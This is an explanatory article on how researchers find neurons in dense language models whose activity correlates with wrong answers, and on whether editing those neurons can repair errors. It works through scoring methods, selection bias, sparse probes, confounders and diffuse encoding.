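# Targeting error-correlated neurons in dense language models, and what sparse decomposition changes

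## Neurons, wrong answers, and what it means to target them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes hundreds of thousands of internal numbers called activations. Some activations are higher, on average, when the model answers a question wrongly than when it answers correctly. If a small set of units correlates with errors, changing those units might change the errors. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) proposes finding the relevant units and then changing them as a programme for the whole field of interpretability, which studies what goes on inside neural networks.

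The proposal makes two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that we can read errors, which means telling from the activations that an answer is likely to be wrong. The second is that we can correct them, which means changing the activations so that the model gives the right answer. Suppose a neuron responds to rare names. Models make more mistakes about rare names, so the neuron will predict mistakes, but silencing it will not supply the facts the model is missing.

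Several papers made it plausible that changing a few neurons might be enough to repair wrong answers, though none of them set out to do that. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) found about four neurons per fact in the model BERT. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) found neurons in the related model RoBERTa that predicted the label in tasks such as sentiment classification. Adding noise to them hurt performance far more than adding noise to random neurons. More recently, *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) reports that editing between 4 and 32 neurons can switch on task-solving in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

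### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. One vector per token runs through the whole stack, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, give the feed-forward computation in the form that recent models use:

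$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad h = W_{\text{down}}\,z$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input vector at one token, $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $h$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream. A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector $z$, and its activation at that token is the number $z_j$. Older models such as BERT have one input matrix where this formula has two, but the difference doesn't affect anything below. Wang and colleagues point out that some authors instead use "neuron" for an entry of the representation vector.

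Multiplying out the second half of the formula gives a sum over neurons:

$$h = \sum_j z_j\, w_j$$

where $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. Each neuron therefore writes in one fixed direction, and its activation settles only how much it writes. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats the layer as a kind of memory on this basis: a neuron's input weights detect a pattern in the text, and its output column holds what the layer adds when the pattern turns up.

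There are a great many of these units. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 348,160 in all. There are also more neurons in a layer than there are dimensions to write in. BERT has 3,072 neurons per layer and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, so the columns cannot all be perpendicular to one another, and a change along one column usually has some component along others. (Superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons, is a related matter.)

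The word "dense" can describe a model or an activation vector. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel feed-forward blocks in a layer and sends each token through only a few of them. A neuron in such a model may be inactive only because the token went to other blocks, which makes it harder to compare the neuron's activity on wrong and right answers. A dense activation vector is one with few zeros. The two properties are independent. A dense model whose $\sigma$ turns every negative number into zero can have activation vectors that are mostly zeros, while a single block of a mixture-of-experts model can have hardly any zeros. The Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B models that recur in this research are dense in both senses. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large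 learned dictionary. This gives a sparse description of the activations without making the model itself any less dense.

### What counts as an error

An error here is an answer that disagrees with a reference answer. Most of the studies use short factual questions, for instance from TriviaQA, and many call the wrong answers hallucinations, but their labelling rules differ. Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and kept a question as an error only if all ten were wrong and the model never declined to answer. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, also asked for ten answers but scored an explicit refusal as incorrect. A question that the model always answers with "I don't know" therefore counts as an error in the second study but not in the first, so a neuron that tracks refusals could look like an error neuron only in the second.

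A more serious difficulty is that wrong answers can have different causes. The model may encode the fact but fail to retrieve it, it may lack the fact and guess, or it may have all the information it needs but make a calculation error.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated failed recall from guessing. They put each question to a model six times and counted the fact as present if the right answer appeared every time and missing if it never appeared. They then changed the prompt, in the harshest condition by placing incorrectly answered questions before the real one. With the changed prompts, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions with a present fact. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected 9% to 51% of those errors, depending on the model and the set-up, but only 0.8% to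 3.2% of the errors where the fact was missing. The comparison somewhat overstates the instruction's benefit, since the instruction partly undoes a disturbance that the experimenters had introduced, but the gap is still very large.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to see how often models lack a fact and how often they fail to recall it. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when asked directly. Much of strong models' apparent ignorance of well-documented subjects may therefore be failed recall, which is encouraging for attempts to correct errors by editing a model's neurons. Most neuron experiments use far smaller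 models, which are presumably missing a larger share of facts. When a fact is missing, an edit can at best turn a confident guess into a refusal (short of a lucky guess), and a score that counts only right answers gives no credit for that.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) contains a clear example of a slip. Qwen-2.5-72B was asked for the determinant of a 4×4 matrix. It got every product and sum right but wrote a minus where the method required a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83. The model wasn't missing a fact, and changing one token would fix the error. It would be surprising if the units behind this mistake were the same ones correlated with inventing a date of birth.

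### Ways to edit a model

The usual edits to a neuron all replace its activation $z_j$ with another number. Because the neuron writes only along the column $w_j$, the immediate change to the layer's output is always a multiple of $w_j$, and the edits differ only in that multiple.

| Edit | New activation of neuron $j$ | Change in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling by $\alpha$ | $\alpha z_j$ | $(\alpha - 1)\,z_j w_j$ |
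| Zero ablation | $0$ | $-z_j w_j$ |
| Mean ablation | its average, $\bar z_j$ | $(\bar z_j - z_j)\,w_j$ |
| Patching | its value in another run, $z'_j$ | $(z'_j - z_j)\,w_j$ |
| Adding a direction $d$ | unchanged in this layer | $\alpha d$ |

Gao and colleagues edit a neuron by multiplying its activation by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3. Values below 1 suppress the neuron, and values above 1 amplify it. Scaling has no effect on a neuron whose activation is already zero.

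Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting it to zero or fixing it at its average. The average is not a neutral state. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares it to averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible", which does not produce "mediocre". In practice, the choice may matter less than this suggests. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scored how much various tasks depend on selected sets of neurons. With one selection method, the score was 0.49 under both kinds of ablation; with another, it was 0.45 under the average and 0.50 under zero.

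Patching replaces a value with one from a different run, for example from a question that the model answered correctly. Agarwal and colleagues tried a version of this on whole layers, swapping in the average activation from correct solutions just before the model wrote a wrong sign. This repaired almost none of the errors. The reverse swap had a much larger effect in Mistral-Small, where activations from wrong solutions broke 79 of 107 correct ones at the strongest setting, but Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4 withstood the same treatment.

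Adding a direction changes the residual stream directly instead of acting on individual neurons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) does this at one layer, at every token after the prompt, with a direction that separates cases where the model will answer "yes" from cases where it will answer "no". The experiment tried to flip answers that were originally right, which is a legitimate way to show that a direction influences the answer, but every success makes a right answer wrong.

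### Four tests

A claim that targeting a unit (a neuron, a set of neurons or a direction) can fix errors should meet four conditions.

1. It predicts errors on questions that played no part in choosing it.
2. Editing it changes errors more than the same edit to random units does.
3. The edit makes more wrong answers right than right answers wrong.
4. The effect carries over to other kinds of question.

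New data is needed because there are so many candidates. Even if none of Gemma's 348,160 neurons were related to errors, about 350 would pass a test with a false positive rate of one in a thousand. How strongly a unit must differ between wrong and right answers, and on what measure, is a separate question.

Random controls guard against a different mistake, which is crediting the chosen neurons with an effect that other disruptions would also produce. Almost any sufficiently disruptive intervention will change some answers. Cavus and colleagues draw the same number of random neurons from the same layers. That is a reasonable minimum, but random neurons with very little output make a weak comparison, so it is better to match the size of the intervention as well. Agarwal and colleagues did this when they subtracted a direction representing "minus" from the late layers and compared the effect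 with that of a random direction of equal size. The random direction changed the sign in 1 of 923 cases across all their models.

Their result for Llama-3.3-70B on determinants also shows why a good random control is not enough. At the strongest dose the subtraction flipped the sign in 42 of 121 faulty solutions where the model had written a minus. In 9 of the 42 that minus had been correct, which leaves 33 repairs. The same dose broke 131 of 138 correct solutions with a minus in the corresponding place, and none of 72 with a plus. So the edit was highly specific, but specific to minus signs and not to mistakes. (The experimenters scored the sign alone and not the final answer, and they collected the two pools separately, so these figures say nothing about the balance in ordinary use.)

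A correction is a wrong answer that an edit makes right, and a disruption is a right answer that it makes wrong. If a model gets 300 of 400 questions right, an edit that corrects 10% of the wrong answers and disrupts 5% of the right ones yields 10 corrections and 15 disruptions. The net loss of 5 right answers lowers accuracy from 75% to 73.75%, even though the correction rate is twice the disruption rate.

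In general, with $W$ wrong and $R$ right answers, a correction rate $c$ and a disruption rate $d$, the net gain is $cW - dR$, which is positive only if $c/d$ exceeds $R/W$. At 75% accuracy the correction rate must be more than three times the disruption rate; at 90% accuracy, more than nine times. Better models are harder to improve in this way because they have more right answers to disrupt. Balanced test sets can also mislead. On 100 wrong and 100 right answers, the same edit would show a net gain of 5.

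Running the edit only on questions flagged by a good error detector can turn the net loss into a net gain. Suppose the detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. If the edit corrects and disrupts flagged answers at the same rates as before, it makes 8 corrections and 3 disruptions, a net gain of 5 instead of a net loss of 5. The units that signal the error need not be the ones edited here, which is one more reason to assess them separately.

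Other work on repairing models already considers both counts. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), which has a model revise its own answers, defines a wrong-to-correct rate, a correct-to-wrong rate and a net benefit. It adds that a net loss on single attempts does not necessarily lower final accuracy when the method takes a vote over many attempts. *RESCUE* (2026), a method for retuning small circuits linked to errors, sets aside the questions the model already answers correctly and uses them to protect the model's existing behaviour.

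Carrying over to other questions is probably the hardest condition to meet, because even a well-identified unit can do different things in different tasks. Agarwal and colleagues found that in faulty determinants, layer 58 of Gemma-3-27B pushed towards a minus sign regardless of which sign the model was writing. In faulty integrals, it reinforced whichever sign the model was writing. Someone who had studied only determinants would have identified the right layer but wrongly predicted how editing it would affect an integral.

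## How a neuron's selectivity for errors is measured

Researchers usually search for error-correlated neurons in six steps. They sample answers from the model, label them right or wrong, choose which tokens to read, record one number per neuron at those tokens, score each neuron by how much its number differs between wrong and right answers, and test the best-scoring neurons on new questions. Two studies that both report hallucination neurons can make different choices at nearly every step.

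### Sampling and labelling the answers

A model that samples its words at random can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Gao and colleagues deal with this by keeping only questions that the model gets wrong ten times out of ten and, for comparison, questions that it gets right ten times out of ten. They collected 1,000 of each. A question that the model answers correctly with probability $p$ passes this filter with probability $p^{10} + (1-p)^{10}$, which is 35% for $p = 0.9$ and 0.2% for $p = 0.5$. Most of the remaining questions are ones the model almost always or almost never gets wrong, so a neuron's contrast is probably larger on this set than on ordinary questions. For their tests, they sampled only one answer per question, which is closer to normal use.

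Other studies label a single answer per question from the start. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) compares each answer with the reference by string matching. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) does the same for two of its three datasets, passes the answers that don't match to a second language model to judge, and leaves out refusals. Labeling a single answer keeps questions of medium difficulty in the data, but it also counts lucky guesses as right answers.

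A label can also apply to tokens instead of whole answers. Cavus and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, apply the ten-out-of-ten filter to whole responses, so it is a little misleading that they describe Gao and colleagues' labelling as token-level and their own as response-level and stricter. After filtering, Cavus and colleagues build one vector of neuron scores per response and label it faithful or hallucinated. Gao and colleagues build two vectors per response, one for the tokens that contain the answer and one for all the others, and only the answer tokens of a wrong response get the error label.

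### Choosing the tokens

In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the mistake is in the last word, and averaging over the whole sentence would dilute whatever signal accompanies it. Gao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mark the answer span in each response and averaged each neuron's score over that span. The tokens outside it serve as a control, because a neuron that is active throughout a bad response may be responding to its style. (The formula printed in the paper gives the error label to the faithful responses. The text says the opposite, so this is presumably a slip.)

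With 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses, this scheme yields 1,000 vectors with the error label and 3,000 without it, of which 2,000 come from non-answer tokens. A neuron that responds to any name or date, true or false, already separates the errors from two thirds of the comparison set. The tests here are stricter because they use only answer tokens.

Some studies instead measure neurons at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Derogar Odolou and colleagues do this, as do Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) in *Readable but Not Controllable*, a study of medical questions. A detector that works at this point can warn of an error before the answer appears, and it doesn't require finding the answer span. But the choice of position largely determines which neurons look selective. When Vankadaru and colleagues compared the top 50 neurons at different token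 positions, the overlap in their four models corresponded to between zero and three shared neurons, slightly more than chance would give.

### Activation or contribution

The obvious number to record is the activation $z_j$. But the output columns $w_j$ differ in length, so two neurons with equal activations can write very different amounts to the residual stream. Gao and colleagues record a neuron's contribution relative to the output of its whole layer, a quantity called CETT:

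$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\,w_j \rVert_2}{\lVert h_t \rVert_2} = \frac{|z_{j,t}|\;\lVert w_j \rVert_2}{\lVert h_t \rVert_2}$$

Here $t$ is the token and $h_t$ is the layer's output at that token. A neuron with activation 0.5 and an output column of length 0.8, in a layer whose output has length 10, has a CETT of 0.04.

The measure comes from research on making models faster. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) introduced it as the "cumulative errors of tail truncation", the error that results from skipping all the neurons that write very little. In that original sense it belongs to a set of neurons $D$, those whose output falls below some threshold:

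$$\text{CETT} = \frac{\lVert \sum_{j \in D} z_j w_j \rVert_2}{\lVert h \rVert_2}$$

*Sparsing Law* (2024) describes a search for the threshold in each layer that produces a chosen CETT. *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models* (2024) reports that skipping neurons does little harm as long as CETT stays at or below 0.2. Gao and colleagues apply the CETT formula to a set containing one neuron. Vaddi and Vaddi expand CETT as "Contribution Estimation Through Token-level Traits" and compute $z_j \lVert w_j \rVert_2$, without taking the absolute value or dividing by the layer's output. CETT scores from different papers can therefore be different quantities.

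The length of $w_j$ is fixed for each neuron, so it scales the neuron's values on wrong and right answers equally and doesn't affect any score that depends only on ranks or on the difference relative to the spread. Dividing by $\lVert h_t \rVert_2$ can change these scores, because that length varies from token to token. If a layer's total output is 10% smaller on wrong answers, every neuron in the layer has an 11% higher CETT on wrong answers even if its own activation is the same. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign of $z_j$, which can be negative in a gated layer. A neuron at $-0.3$ on every wrong answer and $+0.3$ on every right one would separate them perfectly by $z_j$ but not at all by $|z_j|$.

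The CETT values of a layer's neurons need not add up to one, so they are not shares of the layer's output. For example, if two neurons write 3 and −2 along the same direction and no other neuron is active, the layer's output is 1 and the two CETT values are 3 and 2.

These differences seem to have little effect on how well a group of neurons detects errors. Vankadaru and colleagues compared detectors built on CETT, including the division, with detectors built on the gate's output alone, $\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)$. Their AUROCs differed by no more than about 0.005 for each model and position. Each detector combined a selection of neurons from one layer, so the two measures could still rank single neurons differently.

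### Scoring a single neuron

Once each neuron has a number for every answer, the experimenters need to reduce its numbers for wrong and right answers to one score. Let $\mu_W$ and $\mu_R$ be the neuron's means on wrong and right answers, and $s$ the pooled within-group standard deviation. For example, a neuron might have $\mu_W = 0.52$, $\mu_R = 0.48$ and $s = 0.2$.

| Score | Formula | This neuron | Value if there is no difference |
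|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | $\mu_W - \mu_R$ | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ratio of means | $\mu_W / \mu_R$ | 1.08 | 1 |
| Selectivity index | $(\mu_W - \mu_R)/(\mu_W + \mu_R)$ | 0.04 | 0 |
| Cohen's $d$ | $(\mu_W - \mu_R)/s$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| AUROC | probability that a random wrong answer has the higher value | about 0.56 | 0.5 |

The first three scores ignore the spread, so they are poor guides to how well a neuron separates the answers. If the standard deviation were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the ratio would still be 1.08, but $d$ would be 2 and the AUROC 0.92. A nearly inactive neuron with means of 0.002 and 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a ratio of 2 but an AUROC of only 0.51. The ratio and the index are also unreliable when activations can be negative, because the denominator can be close to zero.

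The mean difference has a better justification when the question is how much the neuron writes. Derogar Odolou and colleagues rank neurons by

$$R_j = \left|\,\bar\delta_{j,W} - \bar\delta_{j,R}\,\right| \cdot \lVert w_j \rVert_2$$

where $\delta_j$ is the neuron's activation minus the input to its gate, and the bars denote averages over wrong and right answers. Multiplying by the length of $w_j$ turns the difference into a distance in the residual stream. (The subtraction is an empirical choice: they tried three variants and kept the one that predicted errors best overall.) A neuron with a large but erratic output can rank high on this score without being a reliable detector.

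Terminology is not settled. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), which looks for neurons that distinguish two senses of a word such as "bank", uses the name "Sense Selectivity Index" for the absolute value of Cohen's $d$. It classes neurons above 2 as selective and those below 0.5 as not distinguishing the senses. The example neuron above, at 0.2, would fall well below the lower threshold. However, the two senses of "bank" appear with quite different surrounding words, and there is no reason to expect errors to be as easy to tell apart.

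AUROC depends only on order. To compute it, Vankadaru and colleagues rank all answers by the neuron's value and add up the ranks of the wrong ones:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{R_1 - n_1(n_1+1)/2}{n_1 n_0}$$

where $R_1$ is that sum, $n_1$ the number of wrong answers and $n_0$ the number of right ones. If three wrong answers have the values 4, 5 and 9 and three right answers have 1, 2 and 6, the wrong ones hold ranks 3, 4 and 6. Then $R_1 = 13$ and the AUROC is $(13-6)/9 = 0.78$, because the wrong answer has the higher value in 7 of the 9 possible pairs. Vankadaru and colleagues then replace any value below 0.5 by one minus that value, so that a neuron that is quieter on wrong answers counts as equally useful. With this folding, even a useless neuron scores slightly above 0.5 on average.

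When both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, $d$ determines the AUROC. The difference between a random wrong value and a random right value then has mean $\mu_W - \mu_R$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, so the probability that it is positive is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $d = 0.2$ this gives $\Phi(0.141) \approx 0.56$. A detector that used only this neuron and called an answer wrong whenever the value exceeded 0.5 would be right 54% of the time on a balanced set.

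The formula fails for neurons that are usually at zero. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 on a tenth of the wrong answers and 0 on all other answers. Its $d$ is 0.47, which the formula converts to an AUROC of 0.63. The true AUROC is 0.55, because nine tenths of the wrong answers are tied with the right ones. Yet the answer is wrong whenever this neuron is active. A neuron with a low AUROC can therefore still detect one kind of error perfectly.

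*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses another ranking score, average precision. It gives most weight to the top of the list, so such a neuron scores better on it. The chance level for average precision is the share of positive examples, about 0.2 if a fifth of the answers are wrong, so values from datasets with different error rates are not comparable.

### The best of 348,160 neurons

A given $d$ is weaker evidence that a neuron is related to errors if the neuron ranked first in a large search than if the experimenters chose it in advance. With 200 wrong and 200 right answers, the $d$ of a neuron unrelated to errors varies around zero with a standard error of $\sqrt{2/200} = 0.1$. A single neuron chosen in advance would therefore just reach the usual 5% significance level with a $d$ of 0.2.

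If Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons were all unrelated to errors and independent of one another, about 7,900 would exceed $d = 0.2$ by chance. The largest value would be about 4.5 standard errors above zero, or $d \approx 0.45$ (an AUROC of 0.62). That neuron would look more than twice as selective as the example neuron despite being unrelated to errors, even if the example neuron's difference were real.

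Neurons are not independent, so the largest chance $d$ is actually lower, but it falls slowly as the effective number of independent neurons shrinks. With the equivalent of only 10,000 independent neurons, it would still be about 0.37. More data lowers it faster. For 348,160 independent neurons, it drops to about 0.20 with 1,000 answers of each kind and to about 0.10 with 4,000.

Measuring the chosen neurons on new data removes the exaggeration, but it is easy to do this incorrectly. In cross-validation, experimenters divide the data into several parts, or folds, train a classifier on all but one fold and test it on the one left out, repeating this for each fold. If they choose the neurons once, on all the data, and cross-validate only the classifier, they test it on data they used to choose the neurons. If they chose the 50 most extreme columns from 348,160 columns of independent noise this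 way, using all 400 answers, the cross-validated AUROC would be roughly 0.98. Choosing the columns again for each test fold, using only the other folds, would bring it back to about 0.5.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed a conclusion after choosing units again within each training fold. They studied 1,040 planning problems of eight types and estimated two difficulty scores for each problem from the pattern of successes and failures across models. They then tried to predict these scores from the activations of Qwen 3.5 27B. In their first analysis, the 50 units most correlated with each score predicted it better than all 5,120 units of the layer, with mean squared errors of 0.79 against 1.98 for the first score and 2.53 against 3.65 for the second. The report of that analysis did not document choosing the units again within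 each fold. In the revised analysis, which did choose them again, the full layer predicted both scores better than the 50 units, with errors of 1.25 against 1.53 for the first score and 4.18 against 4.75 for the second. They have withdrawn the claim that a small subset predicts better.

The change is in the direction expected from selection bias, but it is not a clean demonstration of that bias. The layer also changed between the two analyses, from 64 to 52, so the new selection procedure may not account for the whole reversal. The "neurons" are coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output, not neurons in the sense used here, and the targets are difficulty scores instead of right and wrong answers.

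Statistical significance may be weak evidence of selectivity. In the same study, Huang and colleagues classified 4,960 of the 5,120 units as selective for one score or the other, even after a standard correction for multiple testing. Problems of the same type share much of their difficulty, so almost any unit that differs between the eight types will pass such a test. Such a correction limits the share of false positives in the list, but the scores of the top units remain exaggerated.

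Derogar Odolou and colleagues repeat the ranking in each training fold and keep all rephrasings of a fact in the same fold, so a neuron cannot score well just by responding to a fact from the training data. They then use the chosen neurons on two other datasets, where they train the classifier on the new labels but don't use those labels to select neurons.

### Choosing neurons jointly with a sparse probe

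Ranking neurons one at a time takes no account of overlap between them, and the top 50 may all carry the same information. Gao and colleagues, Cavus and colleagues and Vaddi and Vaddi instead fit one logistic regression to all the neurons at once. It estimates the probability of an error as

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j \theta_j x_j)}}$$

where $x_j$ is the recorded value of neuron $j$ and $\theta_j$ its weight. With hundreds of thousands of weights and a few thousand examples, an unrestricted fit could separate almost any set of labels perfectly. The usual solution is to add a penalty on the weights to the quantity that the fit minimises. The L1 penalty is $\lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$. Moving a weight away from zero costs $\lambda$ per unit from the very first step, so the weight stays at exactly zero unless the fit improves by more than that. Most weights do stay at zero,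 and the neurons with non-zero weights form the selection. (Gao and colleagues keep only those with positive weights.)

Correlation between neurons makes the probe's selection less reliable. Suppose two neurons have identical values on every answer, and the best fit needs a total weight of 2 on them. The L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets 1, so it doesn't favour either solution. If the neurons instead differ very slightly, the one that fits the sample better can get all the weight, and in another sample that might be the other neuron. The probe's predictions are about as good either way, but the list of selected neurons then depends partly on chance.

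An L2 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j \theta_j^2$, splits the weight equally between two identical neurons, because giving them weights of 1 and 1 gives a penalty of $2\lambda$, whereas 2 and 0 gives $4\lambda$. But the penalty barely increases when a weight first moves away from zero, so practically every neuron ends up with some weight, and there is no short list of selected neurons. Ranking neurons by the size of their weights doesn't fully fix this, because ten identical neurons each get a tenth of the weight, and all ten may rank below a single neuron that carries less information. The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties. The L1 part still sets the weights of useless neurons to zero, while the L2 part makes correlated neurons enter or leave the model more or less as a group. This seems the better starting point for editing neurons, since silencing only one of two identical neurons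 leaves the other active.

Cavus and colleagues propose checks for this problem. The first tests whether each selected neuron is closely correlated with an unselected one. In Gemma 3 4B, across three question sets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had such a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value. Searching through many candidates does not explain correlations this high, because with only 100 examples, the largest chance correlation among 348,160 independent neurons would be about 0.44. A second check refits the probe on resampled data and measures how far the selections agree, and a third compares the L1 selection with the top of an L2 ranking. At most a quarter of the L1 neurons appeared in an L2 list of the same length.

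Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their probes with five random seeds. The sets of selected neurons had an average Jaccard similarity (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) of 0.467, so two lists of 100 would share about 64 neurons. They reasonably take this overlap as evidence of a real signal, but it is much weaker support for any particular neuron on the list.

A neuron's weight also does not measure its contrast, the difference between its average activation on wrong and right answers. Suppose neuron A's activation increases with answer length and decreases on errors, while neuron B's increases with length only, and length is unrelated to errors. Subtracting A from B cancels the effect of length and leaves the error signal, so B gets a positive weight although its average activation is the same on both kinds of answer. A list of neurons with positive weights can therefore include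 some that are no more active on wrong answers than on right ones.

The strength of the penalty determines how many neurons are selected. Vaddi and Vaddi choose it by cross-validation, and Cavus and colleagues fix it in advance. Gao and colleagues choose the value that maximises the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's own performance on TriviaQA while the selected neurons are suppressed. This makes sense if the aim is to find neurons that are safe to suppress. But it also means that good TriviaQA performance under suppression partly results from the selection method, so it isn't independent evidence about the neurons.

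### What else differs between wrong and right answers

Testing on held-out data protects against chance correlations, but not against selecting a neuron that responds to something else that reliably accompanies errors. The most likely confounders are the question's difficulty, its topic, the length of the answer and the model's confidence.

A question's topic alone can produce most of an apparent error signal. In the medical study by Vankadaru and colleagues, the model PMC-LLaMA got 75% of the questions from one medical exam wrong, but only 7% of those in an automatically generated set based on research abstracts. A score that depended only on which of the four datasets a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.76 over all the questions, calculated from the published counts. The reported AUROC of the probe for this model is 0.77. The two figures are 0.77 and 0.80 for Meditron, 0.72 and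 0.81 for BioMistral, and 0.67 and 0.86 for Llama 3.1. This comparison assumes that the reported figures pool the four datasets, as the question counts suggest. Llama's probe clearly detects more than which dataset a question came from. For PMC-LLaMA, the pooled figure may reflect little else, and probes trained and tested within single datasets ranged from 0.59 to 0.78.

To control for topic, Derogar Odolou and colleagues match every wrong answer with a right one about the same type of relation, such as a person's native language, and limit each relation to at most a tenth of the data. This does not control for difficulty, because the wrong answer in a pair may concern an obscure person and the right answer a famous one.

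A stronger control compares right and wrong samples of the same question. For each question $q$ that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, take the neuron's average over the wrong samples minus its average over the right ones, and then average over the $Q$ questions:

$$D_j = \frac{1}{Q} \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \left( \bar a_{j,q,W} - \bar a_{j,q,R} \right)$$

Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question holds topic, difficulty and wording constant. It can also reveal a signal that is hard to see in the pooled data. Suppose most of the example neuron's standard deviation of 0.2 comes from differences between questions, and the standard deviation among answers to one question is only 0.06. If the difference of 0.04 persists within questions, $d$ rises from 0.2 to 0.67. If it disappears, the neuron was responding to the kind of question.

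None of the five hallucination studies discussed here makes this comparison. Gao et al. and Cavus et al. use a ten-out-of-ten filter that removes the questions needed for the comparison, and the other three studies use one answer per question.

A neuron read at the end of the prompt cannot distinguish a wrong sample from a right one, because the model has not yet sampled anything and the activations are the same either way. Such a neuron can still indicate that the model tends to get a question wrong. The nearest substitute for comparing right and wrong samples is to compare phrasings of one fact, some of which the model answers correctly and some not. Derogar Odolou and colleagues had several phrasings for each fact, but they excluded the facts with mixed results.

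Answer length can still distort a comparison between sampled answers to the same question. Suppose a neuron has the value 0.9 on the first token of a name and 0.3 on each later token. Its average is 0.6 over a two-token name and 0.45 over a four-token name, so if wrong names tend to be shorter, it will look like an error neuron. Matching the answers by length, or measuring only the first answer token, removes this distortion. For longer responses, one can measure a fixed number of tokens from the start. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) compares neuron activations to choose among 64 sampled responses, and can do so after 32 tokens.

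The remaining possibility is that the neuron only tracks the model's confidence. In the medical study, the probability that the model assigned to its own output detected errors with an AUROC of 0.74 in BioMistral and 0.76 in Llama 3.1, but 0.27 in PMC-LLaMA, which was, if anything, more confident when it was wrong. To test whether a neuron carries information beyond confidence, one can compare wrong and right answers that the model gave with equal confidence, or add the confidence score to the probe's inputs and see whether the neuron still improves the prediction. A neuron that fails this test can still detect errors, but it adds nothing to what the output probabilities already provide.

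## What low contrast does and does not show about encoding

If a careful search finds no neuron in a layer that separates wrong answers from right ones by more than a little, but a probe on all the layer's neurons separates them well, that suggests the error signal is spread over many neurons, each carrying little of it. This is called diffuse encoding, and it would make errors hard to correct by editing a handful of neurons. The inference needs both results, because low contrast alone has several other possible explanations. One of them remains possible even when the probe succeeds.

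### How weak neurons add up

Let $K$ neurons all have the same effect size $d$ and the same standard deviation $s$ within each group of answers, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two of them within a group. Averaging the neurons leaves the difference between wrong and right answers at $ds$ but shrinks the noise. The sum of the neurons contains $K$ variances of $s^2$ and $K(K-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, so the variance of the average is $s^2(1+(K-1)r)/K$. Dividing the difference by the square root of this variance gives the effect size of the average:

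$$d_{\text{avg}} = \frac{d\,\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{1 + (K-1)\,r}}$$

A single neuron with $d = 0.1$ has an AUROC of 0.53, which is too low to be much use. If the noise is independent across neurons, the average of 1,000 such neurons has an effect size of 3.16 and an AUROC of 0.99. If the noise has a pairwise correlation of just $r = 0.01$, the effect size drops to 0.95 and the AUROC to 0.75. A correlation that small is easy to miss between two neurons, but shared noise doesn't average out. The effect size cannot exceed $d/\sqrt{r}$, which is 1 here, however many neurons one adds.

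A probe can sometimes avoid this limit because it can subtract activations as well as add them. If half the neurons are more active on errors, the other half are less active, and the shared noise moves them all in the same direction, subtracting one half from the other cancels the noise and brings the AUROC back to 0.99. Correlated noise therefore lowers the AUROC most when it moves the neurons in the same pattern as an error does.

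Removing the ten best neurons barely changes the AUROC, whether the noise is independent or correlated. With independent noise, going from 1,000 neurons to 990 lowers it from 0.9873 to 0.9870. With the correlation of 0.01, it falls by about 0.0001. Even if the ten had three times the effect size of the others, and the probe weighted every neuron optimally, removing them under independent noise would only lower the AUROC from 0.990 to 0.987. Halving the effect size of the average would require removing 750 of the 1,000 equal neurons, or about 970 if their noise is correlated.

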